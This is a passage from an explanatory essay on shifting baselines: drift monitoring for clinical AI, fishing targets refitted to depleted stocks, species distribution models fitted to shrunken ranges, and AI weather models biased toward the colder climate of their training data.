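Here f is the model, m measures its performance, D_t is a labelled set of recent cases, D_val is the validation set that serves as the baseline, and δ is the largest drop in performance the hospital will tolerate. Because D_val stays the same, the test can catch the gradual decline that Guan and colleagues warn may go unnoticed. It will not detect worsening patient outcomes if the model still predicts them as well as before. The formula also doesn't specify which baseline to use after retraining, and if developers validate the new model on new cases, the baseline changes too.

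*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes statistical tests that compare data from before and after a model's release, so the earlier data also serve as a fixed reference. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) compares several ways of choosing the reference for models that predict how breast cancers will respond to treatment. One uses the data on which the model was evaluated during development, another mixes those data with recent output and keeps updating the mixture, and a third uses the first batch of predictions after release. A monitor using the third method treats the conditions when monitoring starts as normal, much as Kahn thought Houston's children treated the conditions they grew up in.

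Monitoring a model's inputs can catch a change before it does harm. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to decide which chronic patients need nursing follow-up. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the recorded values of a blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, in mid-2023. A similar shift in an input with more influence on the model could have affected its final scores, according to Clalit's case study.

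Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, report the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. They suggest judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. Gradual drift might take five to ten years, and a model may not need immediate retraining if its performance stays within set limits. They also discuss predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will update a model, check the update and reverse it if performance gets worse.

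A diagram in the same review plots drift over time against a warning threshold and an action threshold. When drift crosses the action threshold, someone intervenes, and measured drift returns to zero. This makes sense for deciding when to update a model. But if each update follows a 5-point change in the same direction in some measure of patients' health, that measure has moved 20 points after four updates, while measured drift is back at zero. The diagram is simplified, and it doesn't require hospitals to discard the earlier references. The plans for reversing updates may help, because a manufacturer that can restore an old version must have kept it, and could run it alongside the new one as a fixed reference.

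*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) comes closest to describing a practice with two baselines. It concerns AI "judges" that check the output of other medical AI systems, and recommends having the judge repeatedly score a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases, which can reveal changes in the judge. Fixed cases can't show whether the judge is still reliable for the current mix of patients, so clinicians should also review new ones.

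### Fishing targets that follow the stock

Fisheries managers have argued about the same choice for years, with more at stake, because their baseline determines how many fish boats may catch. Many targets go back to the Schaefer model, which describes how fast a stock of size B grows:

yearly growth = rB(1 − B/K)

K is the carrying capacity, the size the stock would reach without fishing, and r is its growth rate when fish are scarce. The stock grows slowly when it is very small, because few fish are breeding, and when it is near K, because food or space is short. Growth is fastest at B = K/2, where it equals rK/4. This amount is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch the stock can replace every year. Managers commonly use K/2 as the target stock size.

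Suppose a stock's carrying capacity, K, is 1,000 tonnes and its target is half of that, 500 tonnes. A stock of 200 tonnes is at 40% of its target and needs to recover. If analysts drop the older data and refit the model to recent years, when the stock has always been small, they might estimate K at 400 tonnes. The target would then fall to 200 tonnes, and the stock would count as on target without having grown.

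The refit also raises the permitted catch. *Unintended consequences of climate-adaptive fisheries management targets* (Szuwalski, Hollowed and colleagues, 2023) describes a common type of rule that lowers the permitted harvest rate as a stock falls below its target and stops fishing when the stock falls below 20% of the target. Under the paper's version of the rule, boats could take 5% of the 200 tonnes (10 tonnes) at the old target and 20% (40 tonnes) at the new one.

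Whether that is a mistake depends on the sea. The next year's change in the stock would be:

| True carrying capacity | Old target of 500 (catch 10) | New target of 200 (catch 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Still 1,000 tonnes | Grows by 54 tonnes | Grows by 24 tonnes |
| Has fallen to 400 tonnes | Grows by 30 tonnes | Stays at 200 tonnes |

If the carrying capacity is still 1,000 tonnes, the refit more than halves the speed of recovery. If it has fallen to 400, the stock can't reach the old target of 500, and a plan that closed the fishery until it did would never reopen it. The sloped rule with the old target would instead let the stock settle at 300 tonnes with a yearly catch of 30, compared with 200 tonnes and a catch of 40 under the new target. So even when the lower target is correct, keeping the old one reduces the catch by a quarter and leaves 50% more fish in the water.

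Szuwalski and colleagues found a similar trade-off in more realistic simulations. They compared "climate-adaptive" targets, recalculated from recent data after productivity changes, with targets based on average reproduction in all years since 1982, with each new year added to the average. These all-years targets work like the third baseline in the table of alarms, which moves but keeps its old data. For snow crab in the eastern Bering Sea, which the researchers expect to produce fewer young as sea ice disappears, the adaptive targets gave catches 19% higher on average from 2030 to 2040. From 2050, the all-years targets gave 10% higher catches and left 28% more crab in the sea.

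They then simulated 539 stocks around the world, with the carrying capacity of each rising or falling by about half in 2040. Adaptive targets raised the total catch by only 3%, while unchanged targets left 8% more fish in the sea overall. The difference came from the declining stocks, where adaptive targets left 34% fewer fish than unchanged targets did, in return for 10% more catch. The simulation used the simple Schaefer model and an abrupt change, so the percentages are rough. The direction of the effect is easier to trust because managers who follow the adaptive rule fish a weakened stock harder as soon as they lower its target.

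### Has the stock shrunk, or the sea?

Fisheries scientists distinguish static from dynamic reference points. A static one compares today's stock with its estimated size before fishing began. A dynamic one, called dynamic B0, uses a model to estimate how big the stock would be today if nobody had ever fished it, given the conditions the fish actually lived through. If the sea once supported 1,000 tonnes and would now support only 400 without fishing, a stock of 200 is at 20% of the static level and 50% of the dynamic one. Comparing the two figures shows how much of the loss is due to fishing and how much to the environment.

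Dynamic B0, an estimate of how large a stock would be now without fishing, is a much better moving baseline than an average of recent catches. In principle it follows changes in the environment and ignores the effects of fishing, but in practice the two are hard to separate. If a model attributes losses from fishing to the environment, the baseline drops too far and fishing looks less harmful than it is. *Incorporating Climate Change Impacts Within Harvest Strategies* (Bessell-Browne, Punt and colleagues, 2025) reports that harvest rules based on static and dynamic B0 perform similarly when productivity varies without a trend. When productivity declines, the dynamic rules produce slightly more catch, but with a higher harvest rate and a smaller stock. The commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific has used dynamic B0 for about ten years, while countries elsewhere are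 still testing it.

The management of jackass morwong, a food fish from southeastern Australia, shows what can go wrong when a target is revised. Young fish had joined the stock in below-average numbers for years, so assessors concluded that its productivity had dropped to a new, lower level and adjusted the reference points. Szuwalski and colleagues date the revised targets to 2018 and say the change led to higher harvest rates and a heated debate. Bessell-Browne and colleagues trace the assumed drop to a 2013 study. Later assessments indicated that productivity had probably been declining all along instead of dropping once.

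Treating a gradual decline as a single drop can produce a misleading baseline. Suppose the number of young fish falls steadily from 100 in 1990 to 70 in 2020. An analyst who assumes a single drop in 2000 and averages the next ten years will take about 85 as the new normal. By 2020, that figure understates the loss since 1990 and is also too high to describe the present. Liu and colleagues' ideal observer had the same limitation.

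Status of Australian Fish Stocks' *Jackass Morwong* (2023) reports that the 2021 assessment estimated the breeding stock at 14% of its unfished level and recommended a catch of zero. The assessment also found that productivity had declined steadily since 1990 and that fishing had exceeded the target rate in 27 of the previous 30 years. In the following year's status reports, ABARES, the government's research bureau, reclassified the stock in the eastern zone as overfished, as its *Fish stocks stable and steady* announced.

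The revised target can't have caused most of this, because fishing was heaviest between 1997 and 2012, before either date given for the change. The new target may not have increased catches much either. The LEO Network (2019) reposted a complaint by the marine ecologist Graham Edgar that boats had landed only 184 tonnes in 2018, compared with an average of 1,500 tonnes a year from 1946 to 1996, and that the limit was three times what they could catch. His main objection was that official reports still classed the stock as not overfished. The lower baseline may have done harm by making a depleted stock look acceptable, which delayed the response.

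Still, the assessors had reason to change the target. King, McFarlane and Punt (2015), in *Shifts in fisheries management*, point out that managers spent many years aiming for a target stock size with little regard for slow changes in the ocean, and that this often failed. Bessell-Browne and colleagues describe Australian stocks that remain below their limits after more than 15 years without targeted fishing and show no evidence of recovery. They advise managers to consider adjusting targets to current productivity when there is a clear and continuing mismatch. Szuwalski and colleagues regard unchanged targets as an acceptable starting point, but accept that a target kept this way may no longer reflect what the stock can produce. The fisheries scientist André Punt is an author of all three papers, so they don't represent opposing camps.

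The disagreement is mostly about how much evidence managers should need before they lower a target. For the Iberian sardine, assessors assumed lower productivity, and the stock then had a run of strong reproduction. Managers of the heavily depleted jack mackerel in the South Pacific kept targets close to the old ones to improve the stock's chances of rebuilding, although few young fish seemed to be joining it. A target mistakenly set too high reduces the catch for as long as it stays in place, while one set too low slows recovery and leaves managers with no reason to expect it. That seems a good argument for lowering targets slowly, but it is weaker where people depend on the catch for food.

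### Keeping both baselines

Weather services use two baselines. The World Meteorological Organization, the United Nations agency for weather and climate, defines a climate normal as a 30-year average and has countries update it every ten years, so the current normals cover 1991 to 2020. It also keeps 1961 to 1990 as a fixed reference for long-term comparison. In a place that warms steadily by 0.02 °C a year, 2026 would typically be 0.4 °C warmer than the current normal and 1.0 °C warmer than the fixed reference. A farmer choosing a crop needs the current normal. Someone measuring climate change needs the fixed reference, although the climate had already warmed somewhat by 1961.

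Fisheries could report their stocks in the same way, so that the 200 tonnes in the Schaefer example would appear as 100% of the current target and 40% of the old one. Managers would still have to decide which target to use, but a manager who starts work in twenty years could see from the records that the target had fallen by 300 tonnes.

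## Wildlife models fitted to today's shrunken ranges

Ecologists usually estimate where a species could live by fitting a model to recent sightings. This can mislead them, because people may have driven the species out of much of its habitat before those sightings began. Refitting a fishing target to recent years can mislead analysts in the same way if the stock was already small.

### How a species distribution model works

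A species distribution model relates the places where people have recorded a species to the conditions there, such as temperature, rainfall and land cover. Researchers apply that relationship to other places, or to a forecast of the future climate, to map where conditions would suit the species. The maps can affect policy. Guidelines for the International Union for Conservation of Nature's Red List of threatened species let assessors use a forecast loss of habitat as a stand-in for a decline in population, according to Keuth, Fritz and Zurell (2026) in *Models used for Red List assessments underestimate climate-related extinction risk*.

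Auffret, Nenzén and Polaina (2024), in *Underprediction of extirpation and colonisation following climate and land-use change*, followed a typical procedure for 84 plants in three Swedish provinces. They divided the land into squares of 5 km by 5 km and noted which squares had records of each plant. They also had data for every square on climate, soil, distance to the coast and the shares of forest, open land and arable fields. They used five standard algorithms to find combinations of these conditions that separated the squares with the plant from those without it. Each algorithm gives every square a number between 0 and 1, and a cut-off converts that number into a prediction of present or absent.

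Each run fitted the model to 70% of the squares and tested it on the other 30%. The test score is the share of presences the model got right plus the share of absences it got right, minus 1. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Often nobody has recorded absences, so programs such as MaxEnt compare the places where the species was recorded with a sample of the surrounding landscape.

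A species' niche is the set of conditions in which it can live. Most models fitted to a species' current range assume that it already occupies all the suitable conditions available to it. If people have removed it from some of those conditions, the model's estimate of the niche will be too narrow, an error known as niche truncation.

### A site at 12 °C

Suppose an animal once lived wherever the average temperature was between 0 and 20 °C, and farmers and hunters then removed it from everywhere warmer than 8 °C. Heat had nothing to do with its disappearance. A simple model could rate the suitability of a temperature T by its distance from the average of the recorded sites:

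S(T) = exp(−(T − m)² / 2s²)

Here m is the average temperature of the sites and s is the standard deviation of those temperatures. S is 1 at the average and falls towards 0 further away. If the old sites cover the range from 0 to 20 °C evenly, m is 10 and s is about 5.8, and a site at 12 °C scores 0.94. If the recent sites cover 0 to 8 °C evenly, m is 4 and s is about 2.3, and the same site scores 0.002. The model fitted to recent records therefore gives a score near 0 to a place where the animal used to live.

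Forecasts go wrong too. Suppose the region has equal areas of land at every temperature from 0 to 20 °C, and that land counts as suitable if its temperature falls within the range of the records. If the region warms by 3 °C, the results are:

| Records used | Suitable land now | Suitable land after warming | Forecast change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent (0–8 °C) | 40% of the region | 25% | Falls by 38% |
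| Old (0–20 °C) | 100% | 85% | Falls by 15% |

A model fitted to the recent records predicts that the animal will soon lose more than a third of its habitat, while one fitted to the old records predicts that the warmer region would still have more than twice as much suitable land as the animal occupies today.

The usual test would not reveal this, because the records held back for testing also come from sites below 8 °C and the truncated model predicts them well. Using one of its two cut-offs, *Persistence Vulnerability of the African Savanna Elephant* (2026) estimated 887,094 square kilometres of suitable habitat across several East African countries, close to the current official range of 889,149. That agreement is encouraging as a check on where elephants live now, but it reveals little about how much lost land would still suit them, because a model could reproduce the present range perfectly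 and miss all of that land.

### Which habitat people leave

Farms and towns concentrate on fertile, gently sloping land with water nearby. Truncation therefore matters more than it would if people cleared land at random, which would leave sites covering most of the original conditions. Britnell, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Ecological marginalization is widespread and increases extinction risk in mammals*, looked for this effect in 4,785 species of land mammal, of which 627 had lost part of their range. They described each species' niche by its climate and terrain, and measured how far its present conditions lay from the centre of its historic niche.

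The more range a species had lost, the further it tended to be from the centre of its niche, and species pushed towards the edge faced a higher risk of extinction even after the researchers allowed for the size of the loss. This edge is defined by climate and terrain, and species did not consistently end up at the geographic edge of their old range. There are exceptions, such as Grevy's zebra, which lost about 90% of its range but retreated towards the centre of its niche, whereas the red wolf ended up at the periphery.

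Protected areas contain a disproportionate share of mountains, deserts and cold tundra, largely because governments created most reserves after farmers had taken the better land. A model trained on data from animals in these reserves may wrongly identify such land as their preferred habitat.

### Fitting the same model to two baselines

Ecologists can measure how range loss affects a model's predictions by fitting the model once to current ranges and once to historical ones. In one such comparison for North American mammals, models based on current ranges drastically underestimated future diversity almost everywhere except coastal Alaska. A comparison for African savanna elephants and giraffes used sightings up to the 1970s as the historical record, and range loss again had an important influence on the predictions.

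The broadest comparison covers 146 living species of land mammal that weigh more than 44 kg. In *The effect of past defaunation on ranges, niches, and future biodiversity forecasts*, Sales, Galetti and colleagues (2022) compared each species' current range with its "natural" range, an estimate of where it would live today if humans had never affected it. They used the same present-day climate for both ranges, so differences between the two niches came from the ranges and not from climate change. They then calculated the share of its natural niche that each species no longer fills. For the animal in the example, that share would be 60%.

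Ninety species had lost range, and 113 showed some niche truncation. On average, 14% of the niche was unfilled, but 12 species, including the Sumatran orangutan and the European bison, had lost more than half of theirs. Eighteen species had moved away from the conditions most common in their natural range. Sales and colleagues call these "climatic refugees", and eight of them, including the Javan rhino, are critically endangered. Another 27 species had moved closer to the most common conditions. A shrunken range is therefore a reason to check the baseline, but doesn't by itself show that the survivors live in poor habitat.

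The forecasts ran to 2090 under two scenarios, one with less than 2 °C of warming and one with almost 5 °C:

| Emissions | Range used to fit the model | Species gaining suitable area | Species losing it | Species with none left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Natural | 125 | 21 | 0 |
| Low | Current | 114 | 32 | 1 |
| High | Natural | 64 | 82 | 2 |
| High | Current | 34 | 112 | 4 |

The abstract reports that ignoring past ranges leads to extinction rates 50% higher, but the counts in the last column don't support so exact a figure. Under high emissions, four of the 146 species lose all their suitable climate when the models use only current ranges, compared with two when they include past ranges. That is a 100% increase from two to four, or a 50% decrease from four to two, and it rests on a difference of two species. The difference in species losing area is better evidence, since using only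 current ranges adds 30 species to that group in the same scenario.

The natural ranges are estimates that combine fossil and historical records, some as old as 120,000 years, with models of climate suitability. Fitting another climate model to them is partly circular, because errors in the first model pass into the second. The approach also assumes that species' tolerances have changed little over that time. Species also need more than a suitable climate. Sales and colleagues found potential for large mammals in western Europe, the Middle East and the Great Plains, but acknowledged that farming may have left too little habitat there and that many animals could return only if people reintroduced them.

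### Old records with new land use

Adding old records to a model can make it overestimate a species' current range. Suppose a naturalist recorded a hornbill in a forest in 1950, and the site is now an oil palm plantation. If a modeller pairs the old record with a modern land-use map, the model will treat plantations as hornbill habitat and predict hornbills in places they have left.

Pang, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *Occurrence–habitat mismatching and niche truncation*, tested both errors on 100 virtual species, which they created in a simulated Southeast Asia. Simulation let them know each species' true range before and after people reduced it, something field data seldom allow. They used 100 years of land-use data to shrink the ranges, sampled records from before or after the loss, and fitted models with and without land use. The errors grew as the species lost more of their range:

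| Records | Land use in the model | Error |
|---|---|---|
| From before the loss | Present-day | Overpredicts the current range |
| From after the loss | None | Underpredicts the historical range |

Adding present-day land use to the recent records corrected the underprediction, because the model could then attribute the absences to cleared land. Models that matched each record with the land use of its own time consistently did better than those that did not. Pang and colleagues advise modellers to extend land-use data as far back as possible, remove records that no longer match their surroundings, and test for any remaining error.

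Land-use data can separate the effects of farming and climate only if some farmed and unfarmed land has a similar climate. If farms cover all the land above 8 °C in the earlier example, no warm, unfarmed site remains to show that the animal can tolerate the heat. Old land-use maps are also scarce, as Montràs-Janer, Suggitt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anthropogenic climate and land-use change drive short- and long-term biodiversity shifts*.

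A similar overprediction occurred with field data on the Pyrenean desman, a small semi-aquatic mammal that lost much of its range in the French Pyrenees in about 25 years. *Can Recent Global Changes Explain the Dramatic Range Contraction* compared a model built on an earlier survey with one built on a later survey. The earlier model predicted a much larger present range, including streams where the desman no longer lives. Its forecast was a poor guide to finding desmans, but it could still help identify streams to restore.

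Forecasts can fail even when the old records and old conditions match fairly well. Auffret and colleagues fitted their Swedish models to plant atlases from the early twentieth century, with climate and land-use data from the 1940s to 1960s, and checked the predictions against records from 1990 to 2020. On average, the models predicted fewer than a third of each species' local extinctions. They were better at predicting where plants had spread and best at predicting where plants had stayed. The predicted extinctions were less likely to have happened in squares where climate and land use had changed most, possibly because plants can survive for a time in conditions that no longer suit them. Some errors may also come from the older atlases, which were often the work of one person who could easily have missed a plant. Using a historical baseline can correct truncation, but the model still lacks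 information about how quickly species respond to change.

### Loss looks smaller and climate risk looks larger

Truncation can make past losses look smaller, as a lowered baseline does in people. *Reconstructing the degree of mammal defaunation throughout the Caatinga* used distribution models to estimate the former ranges of 51 mammals in a dry forest region of South America. If people had removed a species from some kinds of habitat before anyone recorded it there, such a model would underestimate the species' former range and therefore its loss. The study used records from the whole continent, which reduces this risk because a species missing from one warm area may survive in another.

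Field surveys can err in the same direction even without a distribution model. *Shifting baselines increase the risk of misinterpreting biodiversity trends* (2026) warns that bird surveys may underestimate the damage from land use, depending on which conditions researchers choose as the baseline.

Truncation also discourages restoration, because it makes land that could support the species again look unsuitable. Sales and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain the poor results of some earlier conservation work on giant pandas and snub-nosed monkeys, where planners may have mistaken the animals' remaining habitat for their best.

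Models fitted to a species' shrunken range usually overstate the threat from climate change. They make the species seem less tolerant than it is, so moderate warming appears to threaten it. This could bring the species more protection, or persuade managers that it is doomed and that money would do more good elsewhere.

Whether the forecast loss is exaggerated depends on which part of the niche the animal has lost. If the animal in the example survived only at 12 to 20 °C, a model fitted to its recent records would predict the same area of suitable land before and after 3 °C of warming, because land that is now too cool would become suitable as the hottest land became unsuitable. The model would forecast no loss, compared with 15% from the full records, though it would still underestimate the total area of suitable land. Larger forecast losses among big mammals are therefore an average result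 and may not hold for a particular species.

Distribution models also have an unrelated error that makes them underestimate extinction risk. Keuth and colleagues simulated 16 virtual species, all of which eventually died out as the climate warmed, and sampled their ranges without bias before the warming began. Half of the species had to move to follow their climate, and many moved too slowly. For these, the true population would have justified a critically endangered listing after about 14 years on average, but modelled habitat loss delayed the listing to year 25 because the models counted newly suitable land that the species had not reached. For a real species with a truncated niche and little ability to move, the two errors could partly cancel, but it isn't safe to assume that they do.

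### More sightings, mostly recent

Ecologists now have far more data than when they first raised these problems. Volunteers upload large numbers of wildlife sightings, and *From Images to Insights* (2025) describes distribution models that use deep neural networks to combine these sightings with geographic data and fill gaps in sampling. *CISO* (2025) presents a model designed to work with incomplete observations of the species at a site. These methods mainly compensate for places and species missing from the data. If all the observations date from after a species' range shrank, the models still lack data on its earlier range.

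More sightings can make the error harder to notice. In the example, ten times as many recent records would give a more precise estimate of the animal's apparent 8 °C limit, but the limit would still be wrong. *Shifted distribution baselines* (Monsarrat, Novellie and colleagues, 2019) noted that ecologists typically estimate niches from the past few decades of data. *Little long-term change in regional species richness of tropical butterflies* (2025) reported that researchers greatly underuse museum collections, which often go back centuries. No published study appears to have tested a deep-learning distribution model against historical ranges, so it is unknown whether truncation affects such models more or less than older ones.

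*The Future Orchid Diversity of Great Britain and Ireland* (2025) warns that its models are probably affected by significant niche truncation because they use only UK records. Some of the same orchids grow across the Channel today, where the missing conditions may exist. Researchers can fix this by adding data from the rest of the range, and *Accounting for niche truncation to improve spatial and temporal predictions* (Chevalier, Zarzo-Arias and colleagues, 2022) suggests that doing so could make regional forecasts more accurate. But current data can't help if a species has disappeared from the missing conditions everywhere.

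Introduced animals may offer a way round the problem of shrunken native ranges. *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals* (2026) points out that an introduced population may seem to have expanded into new conditions when it has only returned to conditions its species once occupied at home. It recommends that future research use ranges from before human impact to tell the two apart. Introduced populations are an imperfect guide, especially at first. *Potential sources of time lags in calibrating species distribution models* found that four island vertebrates that had invaded continents often occupied different temperatures early in their spread than they did later.

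### How much of the past is on record

For some species the historical evidence is good. In South Africa, researchers have assembled records of more than 30 large mammal species from the late 1400s to the 1920s and used them to trace where each disappeared as European colonists spread. Museum collections, plant atlases and dried specimens provide evidence for many smaller species.

Old wildlife records are patchy, and people didn't collect them to train models. *Long-term ecological data for conservation*, a study of a grouse in northeast China, lists incompleteness and geographic bias among the main obstacles to using such data. A traveller might record an elephant but not a mouse, and only along the road. If the roads ran through lowlands, a model could learn a false preference for lowlands, replacing one truncated niche with another. Researchers also have to find the records, though language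 models may speed up the search.

Conservationists often consider such evidence too unreliable for urgent decisions, much as Pauly's colleagues dismissed anecdotes about tuna. In Undark's *Looking More Deeply Into the Past to Gauge the Planet's Future* (2020), the conservation scientist Samuel Turvey argued that all scientific data are incomplete and biased. Recent sightings are biased too when people removed a species from an area before counting began. A modeller can fit the model to each set of records and report both maps, as Sales and colleagues did, so that readers can see how much the map depends on which records are used.

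For species with no fossils, specimens or written descriptions, it may be impossible to map the former range from records. Sales and colleagues suggest asking experts and local people where the species used to live, although the interviews with fishers and villagers show how far memories can differ. Physiological measurements are another source of evidence, because they don't depend on where the species survives. A laboratory test could show that 12 °C is not too warm for an animal now found only below 8 °C, but not whether the animal would find enough food at a site that warm.

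## Weather models that learned the climate of past decades

AI weather models are the clearest measured case of a stale baseline in a machine. Ecologists often lack records of where a species used to live, but meteorologists have a nearly complete record of recent weather, which engineers use to train these models. The models now match or beat traditional forecasts on many measures while using a small fraction of the computing power. Because the climate warmed over the period the record covers, a model that learns from all of it learns an average climate from decades ago.

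### How a weather model gets its baseline

A traditional weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves physics equations to calculate how it will change. An AI weather model replaces most or all of the equations with a neural network. The network takes in temperature, wind, pressure and humidity across the globe and outputs their values some hours later, often six. Feeding each output back in extends the forecast to several days.

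The training examples come from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather. Weather stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so scientists combine their measurements with a physics-based model to estimate conditions at every point on a grid. The standard reanalysis is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The network learns to predict the conditions in ERA5 at one time from those a few hours earlier.

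Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on data from 1979 to 2017, and Nvidia trained FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. The midpoints of those periods are 1998 and 1997, so when either model forecasts the weather of 2024, its training data is on average more than 25 years old.

Unlike the wildlife models, a weather model receives the current conditions every time it runs, so its input on a hot day is hot. The old baseline matters because current conditions don't fully determine what comes next, and a model that minimises its average error will fill the gap with what usually happened in its training data. A simplified version of this is:

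forecast = M + b(x − M)

Suppose a model forecasts a temperature of bx + (1 − b)M, where M is the average temperature in the training data for that place and season, x is the temperature that current conditions point to, and b, between 0 and 1, is the weight on current conditions. If the place has warmed by D since the training period, the forecasts will on average be too cold by (1 − b)D. With 1 °C of warming and b at 0.6, they would be 0.4 °C too cold. Real networks are far more complicated, but the formula implies that the cold bias should be larger where the climate has warmed more, grow as the forecast reaches further ahead and b falls, and become a warm bias if the model runs in a climate colder than M.

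### Winters that are too cold

Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, compared FourCastNet and Pangu forecasts for the five northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025 with ERA5. They used temperatures over land, leaving out Antarctica and Greenland, and looked at forecasts made two and nine days ahead. The table gives the average error in °C, with negative numbers for forecasts that were too cold:

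| Model | 2 days ahead | 9 days ahead | Hottest 10% (9 days) | Coldest 10% (9 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | −0.35 | −0.45 | −0.91 | Almost none |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.34 | +0.12 |

The researchers also looked for the five-year span in the ERA5 record that the forecasts resembled most. Both models' forecast winters looked like those of 15 to 20 years earlier, and in the eastern United States the gap was 20 to 25 years. For comparison, they tried a persistence forecast, which uses today's weather as the forecast for nine days ahead. It predicts individual days poorly, but its average matched 2020 to 2025 almost exactly because it always uses recent weather.

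The errors were largest on the hottest days. In the ERA5 training years, temperatures at least as cold as the coldest tenth of recent winter days are two to three times as common as temperatures at least as hot as the hottest tenth. Landsberg and Barnes therefore think the cold bias in forecasts for hot days is probably a "pull toward the mean" of the training data.

Two simpler errors together could also produce these figures. AI models of this kind tend to smooth their forecasts, which makes hot days too cool and cold days too warm by similar amounts. If FourCastNet's forecasts were all 0.45 °C too cold, and smoothing also cooled the hottest forecasts and warmed the coldest by 0.45 °C, the hottest days would be 0.9 °C too cold and the coldest days about right, as in the table. The uniform cold error could still come from the old training data, but the larger error on hot days would then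 not be evidence that the models lacked examples of modern heat.

The estimate that the forecasts lag the climate by 15 to 20 years is less precise than the errors in degrees. The forecasts cover the most recent winters on record, so any mismatch can only point to an earlier period. Pangu's average error of 0.07 °C at nine days is far too small to represent 15 years of warming, and its forecasts for Asia did not show the cold bias. Both models started from the American weather service's analysis of current conditions, but Landsberg and Barnes checked them against ERA5, so a small part of the bias may reflect differences between the two datasets.

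The third model Landsberg and Barnes tested was ACE2, a climate emulator from the research institute Ai2. An emulator simulates decades of climate instead of forecasting particular days. ACE2 takes the level of carbon dioxide in the air as an input, so in principle it could connect more carbon dioxide with higher temperatures. They ran it five times from 1940 to 2020 and checked the winters of 1996 to 2010, which the developers had left out of its training data. The average year in that data was about 1975.

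ACE2 was 0.35 °C too cold, and its winters resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier, or about 30 years earlier in the eastern United States. The test climate lay within the range of its training data, which included 2011 to 2019, 2021 and 2022, years that were warmer and had more carbon dioxide than the test period. The model seems to have been too cold because most of its training data came from colder decades.

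The pattern of ACE2's errors supports this explanation. They were largest in North America, Europe and Russia, where winters have warmed fastest, and smaller in summer, which has warmed more slowly. Unlike the two weather models, ACE2 made its largest errors on the coldest days, which have warmed more than the hottest days over much of the northern hemisphere. Landsberg and Barnes conclude that adding carbon dioxide as an input isn't enough to remove the influence of the training period.

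### Forecasting in three climates

An earlier experiment tested whether the bias changes direction in a colder climate. In *Robustness of AI-based Weather Forecasts in a Changing Climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) used three AI models, Pangu, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS, to make a ten-day forecast for each day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4 °C colder than 2023 and stood in for the pre-industrial climate. The weather of 2049 came from a detailed physics-based simulation of a world about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023.

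All three made skilful forecasts in all three climates, which is reassuring about how much they had learned of the way weather moves. But their average temperatures drifted:

| Model | 1955 | 2023 | 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | Warmed by 0.3 °C over ten days | Little drift | Cooled by 0.04 °C a day |
| GraphCast | Warmed by 0.3 °C over ten days | Little drift | Little drift on average |
| Pangu-Weather | Cooled by 0.03 °C a day | Cooled by 0.03 °C a day | Cooled by 0.07 °C a day |

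AIFS warmed in the cold climate and cooled in the warm one, as the formula predicts. In ten days it lost about a quarter of the temperature difference between 2049 and 2023. GraphCast's good average for 2049 was partly luck, because its cooling over land offset its warming over the tropical oceans. Over land, all three models cooled most in roughly the places where the simulation had warmed most since 2023.

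By 2049 in the simulation, the Weddell Sea off Antarctica had lost much of its sea ice and warmed strongly. None of the three models took sea ice as an input, so their forecasts drifted back towards the colder temperatures of the training years, when the ice was more extensive.

Pangu's forecasts cooled at the same rate for 1955 as for 2023, even though its training climate was warmer than 1955, so some of its cold bias does not come from old training data. The cooling that Landsberg and Barnes found in Pangu's forecasts of recent winters may therefore be partly due to a fault in the model. The faster cooling for 2049 is better evidence of a pull towards the training climate.

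### Record-breaking weather

A model that learned the climate of past decades might do worst in weather that its training data never contained. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For every land grid cell outside Antarctica and every calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They counted anything beyond those values in 2018 or 2020 as a record. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though many neighbouring cells belonged to the same event. The researchers did not update the reference values when new weather exceeded them, because the models were not being retrained.

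Zhang and colleagues compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu and Fuxi, with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. Across all weather, most of the AI models had smaller typical errors than HRES. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, made hot ones too cool and cold ones too warm, and had larger errors the more a record exceeded the previous one. The researchers described this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, and as evidence of a structural problem with extrapolation.

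*Science Advances* published the study in April 2026. Erich Fischer, one of the researchers, called it a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (Tandon, 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*). Several papers that year challenged the study's interpretation.

Their first objection is that models such as GraphCast forecast the average of the possible outcomes, because developers train them to minimise squared error. Suppose that tomorrow will reach either 36 °C or 40 °C with equal probability. The model should forecast 38 °C, and if 40 °C breaks the record, the forecast will be 2 °C too low although no better single forecast was possible. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that an ideal forecast of the average will also fall further short on more extreme days. If such a forecast can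 account for 90% of the variation in temperature and everything is normally distributed, it will average 13.5 °C above normal on days that turn out 15 °C above, and 18 °C on days that turn out 20 °C above. The shortfall grows from 1.5 °C to 2 °C even though nothing caps the forecasts.

This explains the AI models' pattern of errors, but not why HRES did better. HRES produces one physically possible outcome, so in the first example it would forecast 36 °C half the time and 40 °C the other half. On the days that reached 40 °C, its average forecast would also be 38 °C, but its root-mean-square error would be 2.8 °C, compared with the AI model's 2 °C. An ideal forecast of the average should beat an ideal physics-based run even on records, so the advantage of HRES must have other causes.

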